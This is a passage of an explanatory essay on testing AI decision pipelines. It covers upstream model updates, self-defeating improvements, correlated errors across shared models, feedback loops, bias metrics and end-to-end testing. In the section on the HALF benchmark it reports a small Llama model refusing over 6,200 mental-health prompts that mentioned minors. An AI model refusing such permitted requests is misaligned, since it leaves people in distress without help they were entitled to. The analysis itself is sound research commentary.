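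The Markup had reported, based on an earlier version of the research, that DEWS had no effect on high-risk pupils. The later estimate is more favourable but still inconclusive. It is also hard to interpret without records of what schools did. Counsellors may have had no effective help to offer, or they may have ignored many labels, much as caseworkers discounted child welfare scores.

Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin could have directed help just as effectively using only information about schools and districts, such as their size, budget and average family income. Scoring pupils individually was slightly more accurate, but this made little difference to who would benefit from help. Ten per cent of the state's dropouts came from five schools, which officials could have identified without scoring any pupils.

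## What happens downstream when an upstream model is changed or shared

Suppose an agency investigates everyone an upstream model flags, and the model's supplier releases a new version. The old version flagged 5% of people and the new one flags 7%. The agency has not changed its rule, but it now investigates 7,000 of every 100,000 people instead of 5,000.

The new version may still be the more accurate of the two. If 6,000 of the 100,000 people warrant an investigation, the results could look like this:

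| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| Wrongly flagged | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Missed | 2,000 | 500 |
| Overall accuracy | 97% | 98% |

The updated model correctly flags 1,500 more people for investigation and wrongly flags 500 more, so the agency has 2,000 more investigations to carry out with the same staff. The agency might have accepted this trade-off, but the supplier made the decision for it.

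### Updates that nobody downstream asked for

Vendors withdraw commercial language models on published schedules, so customers must move to a successor or lose access, as *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) points out. Other changes are unannounced. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 online model services from ten providers over more than four months. Shifts in the probabilities a model gave for a single word or part of a word pointed to 37 suspected changes at 29 of the services.

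Thirty-four of these changes affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download them. When the researchers asked some of the providers about the changes, two said they could not share details, and one of these added that it makes changes regularly. A shift in probabilities does not necessarily mean worse output, and it could come from the provider's hardware or software, but a customer with a fixed threshold would still want to know about it.

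### Self-defeating improvements

It is easy to see how a fixed rule can go wrong when its input changes. Wu and colleagues, who represent connected models as a directed graph, asked whether a better upstream model could make a system worse even after everyone downstream had retrained their models. They call this a self-defeating improvement. Let *v* be the upstream model and *w* a downstream model, let *v*′ be the update and *w*′ the retrained downstream model, and let *L* be each model's error on its own fixed test. A self-defeating improvement occurs when, for at least one downstream model:

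*L*(*v*′) ≤ *L*(*v*) but *L*(*w*′) > *L*(*w*)

To explain how this can happen, Wu and colleagues compare the downstream model with an ideal one that makes the best possible decisions from the original data. They split the difference into three parts:

excess error = upstream error + downstream approximation error + downstream estimation error

Upstream error is the loss that would remain even if the downstream system made perfect use of what it received. It can grow when the upstream test rewards something the downstream task doesn't need. For example, an image model might get better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs alike, which would leave a downstream model unable to identify breeds.

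Downstream approximation error arises when the downstream system is too simple to make the best use of its input. For instance, a rule that only adds up points cannot give the anger in a letter a different weight when the writer is in hospital. Downstream estimation error arises when too little data or an imperfect training method keeps the system from learning the best rule it can represent.

For a benefits office, the split might look like this before and after an update:

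| Share of cases decided wrongly | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible decision from the full letter | 4% | 4% |
| Best possible decision from the model's output | 9% | 7% |
| Best points rule using that output | 11% | 12% |
| The office's actual points rule | 14% | 15% |

Upstream error falls from 5 percentage points to 3, so the new output is more informative. But approximation error rises from 2 points to 5, because the extra information is in a form that a points rule cannot use. Estimation error stays at 3 points, so the office makes more mistakes than before.

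A system with two upstream models can also suffer from what Wu and colleagues call upstream compatibility error, which arises when one upstream model is not the best one to pair with the other. Suppose an office phones the sender of any letter that either of two models flags as urgent. Among 100 urgent letters, the first model catches 60 and the second catches 80, including all 40 that the first misses, so together they catch all 100. The first model's supplier then improves it to catch 80, but these are the same 80 that the second model catches. The office now misses 20 urgent letters, and it cannot identify them by changing how it combines the two flags.

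Wu and colleagues leave open whether making an upstream model fairer could make a downstream model less fair. The earlier example of an agency with a shared threshold suggests that this can happen when the downstream system is a fixed rule. In that example, a flag that was wrong for 5% of Group A and 1.7% of Group B led to five wrongful investigations in each group of 1,000. If an update cut Group A's error rate to 1.7%, the flag would be more accurate and its error rates would be equal, but Group A would have about two wrongful investigations while Group B still had five. Nobody would be worse off, so it is debatable whether this counts as a harm, but an audit of final decisions would find a new gap between the groups.

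### Detecting cars and pedestrians

Wu and colleagues tested the idea on the kind of system a self-driving car might use. An upstream model compared images from two cameras and estimated disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the images. Near objects shift more than distant ones, so disparity indicates distance. Downstream models used these estimates to detect cars and pedestrians.

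The researchers had trained the original upstream model to minimise errors in distance. They replaced it with one that they had trained to minimise errors in disparity, which cut the average disparity error from 1.28 to 1.21. Then they retrained the detectors. The table gives each detector's average precision, a score that rises when a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms:

| Detector | Old upstream model | New upstream model | Perfect disparity |
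|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Three of the four detectors got worse. The new upstream model was more accurate for near objects but less accurate for distant ones. Most cars in the images were fairly far away, so the car detectors received worse information about most of them, which is a rise in upstream error.

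The pedestrian result needs a different explanation, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new estimates were better. But the detectors had trained on pedestrians at every distance, and the noisier data about distant ones probably made it harder for them to learn a pedestrian's shape. When Wu and colleagues retrained the detectors on nearby pedestrians only, the new upstream model gave better results than the old one, with 34.20 against 30.53 for Point-RCNN and 46.14 against 44.10 for Frustum PointNet. For Point-RCNN, though, retraining only returned the score to about its level before the update.

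The last column of the table shows that perfect disparity estimates would have greatly helped every detector, which is a reason not to avoid upgrades. The experiment covers one system and one replacement, so it shows that self-defeating improvements happen in realistic conditions but not how often. Some engineering methods assume that they never happen. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025), for example, assumes in its analysis that a better model in one position never harms the others.

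A medical experiment found a similar problem in a new system built from separately chosen models. In *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) divided the diagnosis of abdominal pain into ordering tests, interpreting the results and naming the illness. They picked the best of eight language models for each step and combined them. On 1,190 real cases, this combination diagnosed 67.7% correctly, while one of the best alternatives reached 77.4%. The combination of top models beat only two of the 25 others. On a separate set of cases, the model it used for the final diagnosis had been right 78% of the time when carrying out all three steps itself.

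One possible reason is that Bedi and colleagues chose the first model by rewarding it for covering the recommended kinds of test with as few tests as possible. This saves money but may leave the diagnosing model short of information, in which case the loss would be another example of upstream error.

### What changes when a language model is updated

An update can raise average accuracy and still turn many right answers into wrong ones. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had successive versions of several language models rate how relevant a passage of text was to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. They kept the instructions fixed and compared the ratings with human ones from two collections. These are three of the updates:

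| Update | Exact agreement, 2019 collection | Exact agreement, 2020 collection | Pairs that went from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8% → 54.1% | 58.8% → 62.0% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash | 45.0% → 46.7% | 51.6% → 51.2% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% → 35.6% | 60.3% → 38.7% | 28.0% |

The first update was a clear improvement on both collections, but about one in 18 query-passage pairs lost a correct rating. The GPT update was much more damaging. Yu and colleagues describe the 28% as a share of the ratings that the older version got right, but it must be a share of all ratings, because agreement fell by more than 20 percentage points. The newer version therefore lost about half of the older one's correct ratings.

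The same update raised agreement on the 2019 collection from 39.0% to 45.1% under a second set of instructions, which required the model to first judge whether the passage answered a list of questions. One update can therefore help one organisation and harm another that uses the same model, so neither can rely on the other's test.

Yu and colleagues also used Gemini 3.8 Flash to classify the new mistakes that later Gemini versions made under the longer instructions. In 18% of these mistakes, the later version's reasoning was sound but its score contradicted it. A person could notice the contradiction by reading the explanation, which a downstream rule that takes only the score doesn't receive.

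When a downstream system selects the highest-ranked cases, a change in their order matters more than a change in the average score. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals. Turnover in the top 30% was 37% between Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6, 39% between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, and 59% between Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2. Some of this turnover would have occurred even if the same version had scored the proposals twice, because the models' word choice was partly random, although repeated scores generally agreed well.

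Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It could still list each proposal's defects and justify its score specifically, but a selection based on its scores would mostly have depended on how the software broke ties. The other updates also didn't fit the common belief that newer models are harsher judges. Qwen became more lenient, and Gemma's shift towards strictness was too small on ordinary proposals to be certain.

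Zhang and Yang argue that the right response depends on how the scores have changed. If every score has risen by a similar amount, the organisation can adjust its threshold. If the cases now rank in a different order, no adjustment of the old scores will reproduce the new ones, so the organisation has to score the old cases again. If the new version gives nearly every case the same score, the organisation should not use it for that task.

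Shifts in the general level of scores seem to be common. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared 12 models on school essays and found that all five version changes altered how severely the models marked. The largest shift was 133 points on the 1,000-point scale of a Brazilian university entrance exam. A school that changed versions between two year groups could have mistaken this for a steep decline in its pupils' writing. In four of the five cases, agreement with human marks also changed, so a routine accuracy check would often have given some warning. Calibrating the scores against human-marked essays removed almost all of the 133-point shift but did not correct the misjudgements particular to each model. One model's provider withdrew it halfway through the study.

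If an organisation could predict which cases an update will make worse, it could send them to the old version or to a person. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested several warning signs, such as low confidence and disagreement between versions, on small open models, and found that the best sign depended on the task and the update. In three trials, they sent the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old version, but only one trial produced a clear gain, of 1.8 percentage points. The gains were limited because the old version also gave wrong answers where the new one would have been right.

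### Users the supplier does not know about

A supplier can warn its customers about an update only if it knows who they are. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) calls unknown users "undeclared consumers" and also warns that "changing anything changes everything". The two problems make each other worse, since an update can affect systems the supplier doesn't know about.

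Suppose the team that runs the benefits office's tone labels wants better replies to frightened claimants, so it splits "distressed" into "distressed" and "frightened". The staff who write the replies approve. But the scoring rule, which another team built from the same database, still gives 30 points for "distressed" and has no entry for "frightened", so that label adds no points. A frightened claimant with a health condition on file now gets 20 points instead of 50 and no phone call. The software reports no error, and the new labels do better on the labelling team's tests.

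In their graph of AI supply chains, Hopkins and colleagues use the term "hidden interactions" for connections too far upstream for a component's operator to see. An agency might buy an income check from one company and a fraud score from another, and treat agreement between them as confirmation. If both companies use the same tool to read scanned payslips, one misread figure could produce both results.

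They also define "dispersed control", which exists when somebody upstream can make a change that no available change downstream can reverse. If a new model gives the same label to two kinds of letter that the old model distinguished, the downstream office cannot restore the distinction from the label alone. It would have to persuade the supplier to restore it, find another supplier or read the letters itself. If both teams worked in the same organisation, they could at least talk to each other. The graph also helps explain why reasons for a decision become less accurate as they pass between companies.

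Hopkins and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image classifiers and found that a stronger fairness requirement on a base model left its adapted versions with a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The downstream developers in this experiment fine-tuned the base model, meaning they trained it further, rather than using its outputs as inputs. The result therefore cannot be used to predict how a fairer risk flag would affect a scoring rule.

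### When several organisations share a model

An upstream error does more harm if every organisation a person turns to makes the same one. Suppose two lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their errors are independent, both lenders refuse 1% of those applicants. If all the errors come from the same upstream model, both refuse up to 10%. Between these extremes, the share depends on the correlation between the errors, written ρ:

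share refused by both = 0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09ρ

Suppose two lenders each wrongly refuse 1,000 of the same 10,000 creditworthy applicants. If their errors are independent, 1,800 people are refused by one lender but can borrow from the other, and 100 people are refused by both. If their errors are identical, 1,000 people can't borrow from either. Testing each lender separately would find the same error rate in both cases.

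Sharing may still be worthwhile if the shared model is much more accurate. If it wrongly refused only 4% of creditworthy applicants, total wrongful refusals would fall from 2,000 to 800, but the number of people refused by both lenders would rise from 100 to 400. Whether to share the model depends on how much worse it is for an applicant to get no loan than to have to apply twice.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) found that commercial models tended to fail on the same cases. On one set of about 63,000 texts, three companies' tools for judging sentiment were wrong 7.8%, 9.5% and 12.2% of the time. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on about 0.09% of the texts. In fact, all three were wrong on 3.9%, which is half of the texts the best tool got wrong.

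Improving one tool did little for the cases that every tool got wrong. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's tool became 2.5 percentage points more accurate on a set of Chinese reviews. It corrected 78 reviews that all three tools had got wrong but newly failed on 78 others that the other two tools also got wrong. Across all the updates that Toups and colleagues examined, cases that every other tool had failed on made up 27% of the possible improvements but only 10% of the actual ones.

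Some inputs are hard to judge, which could partly explain why models fail on the same ones. Toups and colleagues found that tools for recognising facial emotions failed together more often when human annotators disagreed, though they also failed together on some images that people found easy. The researchers could not test whether shared data or components were responsible, because the companies disclose too little about their products. When two dermatologists and two models judged 656 images of skin lesions, the dermatologists' results overlapped even more than the models' did. But the models failed together most often on the darkest skin, at a rate 8.2 percentage points above what independent errors would produce, while the dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone.

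Buying models from different suppliers gives less protection than one might expect, because the models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between language models and a different kind of judging model.

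The same overlap limits the value of asking several models to check each other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. By a standard formula, their combined evidence is worth that of about 3.5 independent judges:

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Kim and colleagues also simulated how correlated errors might affect job applicants. In the simulation, 20 firms with the same vacancy each invited the top quarter of applicants to an interview. If the firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank real CVs, about 20% got none. Some of these people were no doubt unsuited to the job, so not all of these rejections were harms.

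Their second simulation, in which each firm could hire only one person and applicants could choose between offers, was more favourable to sharing. When all the firms used the same model, the applicants who found jobs got ones they ranked higher, because the same people received several offers. Since the number of vacancies was fixed, a shared model affected who went without a job more than how many did. This reasoning suits a labour market better than a benefits system, where wrongly refusing one claimant does not free a place for another. The firms did worst with a single shared model, which was less likely than a mixture to find them the best applicants.

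### Decisions that return as inputs

A decision can also affect the later output of the model that helped produce it. When the benefits office suspends the man's payment, the suspension goes into his case record. If he writes again and the language model reads the record alongside his letter, its summary may mention a missed appointment and a previous suspension, so any mistake in the first decision becomes evidence in the second. Similarly, each child welfare investigation adds to the file that later raises a family's risk score.

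Wu and colleagues' acyclic graph can represent such a loop only if each year gets its own copy of the pipeline, with an arrow from one year's decision to the next year's record. Hopkins and colleagues allow cycles. They warn that hidden interactions and dispersed control make cycles more dangerous, but they do not measure the effects of cycles.

The size of the effect would depend on how often the model wrongly flags families with and without a past investigation. Suppose an agency assesses the same 10,000 families every year and none of them needs an investigation. The model wrongly flags 5% of families with no past investigation on file and 15% of those with one, and the agency investigates every family it flags. In the first year, no family has a past investigation on file, so the agency investigates 500. In the second year, it investigates 15% of those 500 and 5% of the other 9,500, a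 total of 550.

The outcome depends on how long the record lasts. If the model uses only the previous year's record, the number of families investigated settles at about 556 a year. If the record is permanent, 40% of families have an investigation on file after ten years, and the agency investigates about 900 families in the eleventh year. In the long run, nearly every family has a record and the number approaches 1,500 a year, even though neither the families nor the model has changed.

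A loop can also correct mistakes. If the record clearly states that an investigation found no cause for concern, and the model weights this properly, a wrongful investigation could protect a family from another one. The upstream model would need to receive the result of each investigation as input, as well as the fact that it took place.

Feedback loops also make updates harder to undo. The agency at the start of this section could return to the old model after a year, but the 2,000 additional people it had investigated would still have an investigation on file. If that record raised the rate at which the old model flagged them from 5% to 15%, about 200 more of them would face another investigation the following year.

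## What tests of a single model leave out

Suppliers often publish test scores with a new model version, and an organisation that buys the model may run a few tests of its own. Most are component tests, which cover one model's output by itself. The tester gives the model a fixed set of inputs with known answers and reports an average, such as the share of letters it labelled correctly, or a bias measure, such as the difference in average score between two groups. The test ends before the output reaches the downstream system, so the result is the same whatever that system does with it.

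### What average accuracy leaves out

Suppose the benefits office's tone model labels 92% of test letters correctly. Four fifths of the test letters are routine and the rest are difficult. The model labels 98% of the routine letters correctly and 70% of the difficult ones. The office then buys a tool that answers most routine letters, so difficult letters now make up three fifths of what reaches the tone model. Its accuracy falls to 81%, although nobody has changed the model.

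A test designed for one use can also miss errors that matter in another. A tester might accept either "angry" or "distressed" for the man who had fallen, because either label would lead to a suitably careful reply, but the two labels differ by 30 points in the scoring rule.

Average accuracy also gives every error the same weight. A missed risk flag may mean that one writer doesn't get a phone call, but make no difference to another who already has 50 points. When the output goes to a person, the effect of an error depends on which outputs that person considers. The child welfare teams in Colorado largely ignored scores in the middle of the scale, so a two-point error there would have mattered less than the same error near the top. An average can also hide opposite changes. Case notes, for example, narrowed the racial gap in false positives overall but widened it among families who had notes.

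Some decisions are right only if many separate judgements are right. *InsClaimBench* (2026), from researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities, contains 3,780 test insurance claims, each with an average of about 23 yes-or-no rules to judge. Among six recent models, including GPT-5.6, the highest accuracy on single rules was 95.5%, but no model judged every rule correctly in more than 36.9% of claims. Independent errors would produce roughly this result, since 0.955 to the power of 23 is about 0.35.

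Human experts who judged a sample of the claims were right on 94.0% of individual rules, slightly less than the best model, yet they got every rule right in 92.5% of claims, so their errors must have been concentrated in a few claims. The two figures imply that they got about 80% of the rules wrong in those claims, which seems implausibly high. Still, the contrast shows that an accuracy figure reveals little about how errors are distributed.

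The models' most common errors were also not always the ones most closely linked to a wrong payment decision, so a developer who fixed the most common error first might not improve many decisions. However, the researchers asked about rules and payment in separate requests, each with the full claim file. Only the request for the amount to pay included an earlier output, the model's own decision that the claim was payable. *InsClaimBench* therefore mainly measures how reliability differs between levels of a decision, and provides little evidence about how an error in judging a rule affects a later step that takes that judgment as input.

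### Bias measures and who is selected

Bias measures have a similar weakness. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, tested whether common measures predict which groups lose out when a model's scores are used to decide who gets a limited number of places. They ran ten open models, ranging from 1.1 billion to 70 billion parameters, on two tasks.

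In the first task, the models scored CVs for four real job advertisements. GPT-3.5 had written six CVs for each job, with high, medium or low chances of success, and the researchers added names that suggested a candidate's gender and one of four racial or ethnic groups. Each pool had one candidate from each of the eight resulting groups, and the simulation selected the one or two with the highest scores. In the second task, the models graded English essays by native speakers and by learners from ten countries, and the highest-scoring essays won.

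The researchers calculated four bias measures from the scores alone, then compared them with the gaps in selection over many simulated rounds. One measure was the difference between two groups' average scores. Two others, Jensen–Shannon divergence and earth mover's distance, measure how far apart the groups' whole distributions of scores are. The last, rank-biserial correlation, takes every possible pair of candidates from two groups and subtracts the share of pairs in which the second group's candidate scores higher from the share in which the first group's does. The table shows how well each measure predicted the gaps, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none:

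| Bias measure | CVs: all candidates | CVs: qualified candidates | Essays: all candidates | Essays: qualified candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in average score | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The difference in average score worked well for essays but was almost useless for CVs. An employer who used it to choose the fairest model could have picked one of the more biased ones, because the common measures often ranked those as fairer. The measures' reliability also varied by group. For CVs, some rose as the selection gap widened for certain groups but fell as it widened for others.

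Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the shape of the score distributions explains the difference between the tasks. The essay scores were fairly symmetrical, but most CV scores were bunched near the top, with a few very low ones. A small invented example shows why this matters. Four of the five applicants in Group A score 0.90 and the fifth scores 0.40, while all five in Group B score 0.80. Both groups average 0.80, so the difference in average score is zero. Who is selected depends on the downstream rule:

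| Downstream rule | Group A selected | Group B selected |
|---|---|---|
| Take one applicant from each group and choose the higher score | 80% | 20% |
| Accept every score of 0.85 or more | 80% | 0% |
| Accept every score of 0.50 or more | 80% | 100% |

The rank-biserial correlation here is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in favour of Group A. This equals the gap under the first rule because both come from comparing applicants in pairs. The simulated selections also went by rank, which probably helps explain why this measure did so well. Under the third rule, the correlation would point to the wrong group. A better bias measure is therefore useful, but the tester still needs to know how the downstream system will use the scores.

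The study simulated the selections and used models from 2023 and 2024, so it does not show how biased today's hiring systems are. Its finding about the measures should hold for longer, because it depends mainly on the distribution of scores and the selection rule.

### Weighting bias by the harm it could cause

Tests can also get closer to real use by giving more weight to bias where it could do more damage. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) does this for eight language models, using twelve datasets from nine applications. It classes medicine, law, recruitment and mental health as severe, with a weight of 3. Education, recommendations and translation have a weight of 2, and news summaries and general chatbots a weight of 1.

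For each application, the researchers found or adapted a suitable dataset. Many of the tests give the model versions of the same input that differ only in details such as gender or ethnicity, then measure how much its output changes. Each dataset produces a fairness score from 0 to 1, and the overall score is a weighted average:

HALF score = 100 × sum of (weight × fairness score) ÷ sum of weights

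The recruitment test is fairly close to a real decision. The model accepts or rejects a CV for a particular job, and the researchers then change only the candidate's identity. This change reversed the decision in 9.1% of cases for Claude 4 and 37.0% for the smallest Llama model. A general test of stereotypes would not have produced these figures. The results also varied greatly between applications. GPT-4.1 scored 0.77 for fairness in film recommendations but 0.10 on one of the mental health tests, so a buyer can't assume that a model with little bias in one use will have little in another.

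HALF still tests a model in context rather than a pipeline. Every test ends with one model's answer, which is not passed to a threshold, a second model or an official. If an employer used the model's acceptance as one of several signals, far fewer than 9.1% of final decisions might change. The test also would not show which candidates would be invited if the employer took only the top few.

The weights depend on the type of application, although the harm comes from the final decision. Summaries count as mild because readers can usually check the original and other accounts. That is reasonable for news but not for an asylum interview that an official may have little time to reread. Mekky and colleagues say that translating an asylum application should count as severe, and they invite users to change the weights, so an office could treat asylum summaries the same way.

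The weighting may also matter less than the paper suggests. The paper reports that weighting changes the ranking of models substantially, but its unweighted totals don't match the individual scores it publishes. A plain average of those scores gives nearly the same ranking as the weighted average, with only two pairs of neighbouring models changing places.

Refusals show most clearly what HALF leaves out. One small Llama model refused more than 6,200 prompts in a mental health test, often because they mentioned a minor or a teenager. HALF treats these empty outputs as low fairness, but in a pipeline their effect would depend on what the software does with a blank. The benefits office's scoring rule would add no points, so a young person in distress might not get a phone call. If the software sent every blank to a staff member, the same person might get more careful attention than anyone else.

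### Right once and right every time

A model that answers a question correctly may get it wrong the next time, or fail when the question changes slightly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, in families of four similar ones. One question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

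The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly on every repeated try, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five had a perfect score on the more lenient measure, which allows several tries, so their failures came from inconsistency rather than a lack of ability.

Someone who gets an odd answer from a chatbot can ask again, but software usually acts on the first answer it receives. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy per answer could still fail most tasks that have many steps. At 97%, a model would fail just over half of 23-step tasks, assuming that errors are independent and every step must be right. Under the same assumptions, a benefits pipeline with four steps would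 get them all right 89% of the time.

For a short pipeline, the larger concern may be who receives the errors. Suppose 1,000 claimants each write to the office once a month and the model labels 97% of their letters correctly, making 360 errors a year. If the errors fall at random, about 306 people get at least one wrong label. If the model mislabels every letter from the same 30 people, perhaps because of how they write, those 30 get all 360 wrong labels, twelve each.

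Average accuracy is 97% in both cases. The second pattern would score better on a test that put every letter through the model four times, with 97% of letters always right compared with 89% for the first. Yet the second pattern may well be worse, because its errors affect the same people every month. It could also be easier to correct, if somebody discovered what the misread letters had in common. A consistency test is therefore most useful when it also reports which inputs fail repeatedly.

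The original question in each family had caused at least one error in a panel of earlier models, and 73% of the wrong answers came from mistakes in visual perception. The 85.8% figure is therefore not an estimate for reading letters, and the results are more relevant to a tool that describes photographs, such as the one the Disclosure and Barring Service uses for referrals. Cheaper models may also be less consistent than the leading ones. The twelve models that Kelly and colleagues highlight include fast, low-cost versions, and the lowest consistency score among the twelve was 18.6%.

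### What component tests do well

Component tests are quick to repeat. An office that has labelled 500 letters can run every new model version on them within hours. The tests also reveal faults before anyone's payment depends on the output. Some results are bad enough to justify rejecting a model without further study. If a detector flags four out of five honest essays, a university can reject it without waiting to see how misconduct cases end.

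Tests of individual components help engineers find the part that is at fault. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends using both component and end-to-end tests, because failures are hard to diagnose from end-to-end results, while component tests may miss faults in how the parts fit together. In *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (2026), an assistant had to ask users for any missing detail. In one scenario, its logs showed that it had correctly identified the duration as missing but then asked about the date and time. The researchers changed only the component that wrote the questions, and success in that scenario rose from 50% to 100%. According to *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026), tests at each stage can also reveal how later stages respond to an earlier failure.

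Testing the model on its own may be the only practical option for a supplier, because a company that sells a general language model cannot know that a benefits office will turn the model's tone labels into points. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that suppliers should disclose whom they provide models to, and that the organisations using the models should evaluate them in their own setting. This seems a sensible division of work, as long as those organisations have the staff and data to carry out the evaluation.

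It is dangerous to treat one model's pass as proof that the whole system is fair, because the theorems on composition show that this does not follow. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that the absence of measured disparity on a popular bias test does not establish that a model is fair, even for one use.

### Why fuller tests are rare

The records needed to follow a case from letter to decision are often private, so testers often use invented letters instead. A supplier can't simply ask a benefits office for claimants' medical records, and the office may already have removed the personal details needed to compare groups.

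Different organisations may also own different parts of the pipeline. The supplier has the model, the office has the scoring rule, and a court or appeals body may have the only record of which decisions were wrong. Anthis and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot test a model thoroughly without information its developer holds. Raman and colleagues consider a whole system harder to test than a model because the results depend on the system's users and setting. For instance, a speech recognition error may do little harm in a private note but a lot in a court transcript.

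Outcomes can take years to appear. Wisconsin gave pupils dropout scores at about 13 or 14 and could not tell for several years whether they would graduate on time. In that time, a supplier could have replaced a language model many times, and the test results would apply to a version that nobody uses.

Other outcomes never enter the records. A lender that refuses 200 of 1,000 applicants can find out how many of the other 800 repay, but not how many of the 200 would have done so. If the office doesn't phone a distressed claimant, it may never learn that the person needed help. Its records then contain only the errors somebody noticed, so the system looks more accurate than it is.

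### What a better component test could fix

An organisation can correct several of these weaknesses without testing the whole pipeline. It can draw test letters at random from those that reach the model, test each one more than once, count blanks separately, and report errors by group at the threshold it uses. A supplier that does not know the threshold can publish error rates at several.

It can also test whether the model responds to the detail that matters. *DecisionPivot* (2026) uses sets of similar cases in which changing one detail usually changes the correct answer. Two models with similar overall scores differed markedly in how often they got both cases in a pair right. The benefits office could test two copies of a letter, one with "I can't keep doing this" and one without, and check whether the risk flag changes.

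These improvements would still not show how the flag combines with a claimant's other points. If the downstream system is a fixed rule, the office can find out by running stored letters and case records through both the model and the rule, which is already an end-to-end test of the automated part.

An official's response is harder to predict from stored data. Better tests of the summary could measure how often it leaves out a sentence like the man's last one, but they couldn't show whether an official with 40 cases to finish that day would open the original letter, or whether reading it would change the decision to suspend his payment.

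## How to test a whole pipeline

An end-to-end test of the benefits office starts with a claimant's letter and ends with the phone call the claimant does or doesn't get. In *SETA*, Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) examine each component while the whole system runs, to find which one caused a wrong result. An office can do much the same with six procedures, starting with a map of who uses each output and a written agreement on what it means.

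### Map every user of an output

To draw the map, the office needs a list of everything its models produce and the logs of who or what reads it. Someone then follows each reader to whatever that reader produces, and continues until the trail ends in a decision about a person. For the tone label, one trail leads to the staff who choose a style of reply, and another leads to the scoring rule, which the team that maintains the label may not know about. The office can measure its progress by the share of logged reads it can match to a known user and purpose.

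Staff can also delete the label in a test copy of the system and see what stops working. They should compare decisions as well as error messages, because the scoring rule would accept a blank and add no points. The map misses copying that leaves no trace. If a manager exports the labels to a spreadsheet once a month, the log shows each export as a single read and doesn't record what happens to the spreadsheet afterwards.

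The same exercise shows what the office needs to record. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 184 failures of multi-agent systems, in which several language models exchange messages and carry out tasks. In at least 21% of the failures, developers could not reliably find the cause from logs that contained only outputs. The office should therefore also record each component's input, version and settings.

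### Write an interface contract

An interface contract sets out what an output means, what people may use it for and how often it may be wrong. A contract for the tone label might read:

| Term | Tone label |
|---|---|
| Meaning | The model's best guess at the main tone of one letter, with its probability |
| Permitted uses | Choosing a style of reply; adding points towards a phone call |
| Prohibited use | Evidence about entitlement or honesty |
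| Inputs covered | Typed letters in English, up to two pages |
| Error limit | Misses at most 10% of distressed writers in each language group, among people whose phone call depends on the label |
| Changes | Two weeks' notice and a replay of archived cases |

The error limit covers people close to the threshold because an overall limit would allow most of the mistakes to fall on them.

Contracts also let engineers test a large system in parts, using assume-guarantee reasoning. *A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems* (2023) defines a contract as a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption about the component's surroundings and G is what the component must ensure whenever A holds. The tester checks each component on inputs that meet its assumption, then checks that every upstream guarantee is strict enough for the downstream assumption that relies on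 it. If the scoring rule assumes that the label misses at most 10% of distressed writers, but the model guarantees only a miss rate of at most 20%, both can pass their own tests even though the guarantee is too weak for the assumption.

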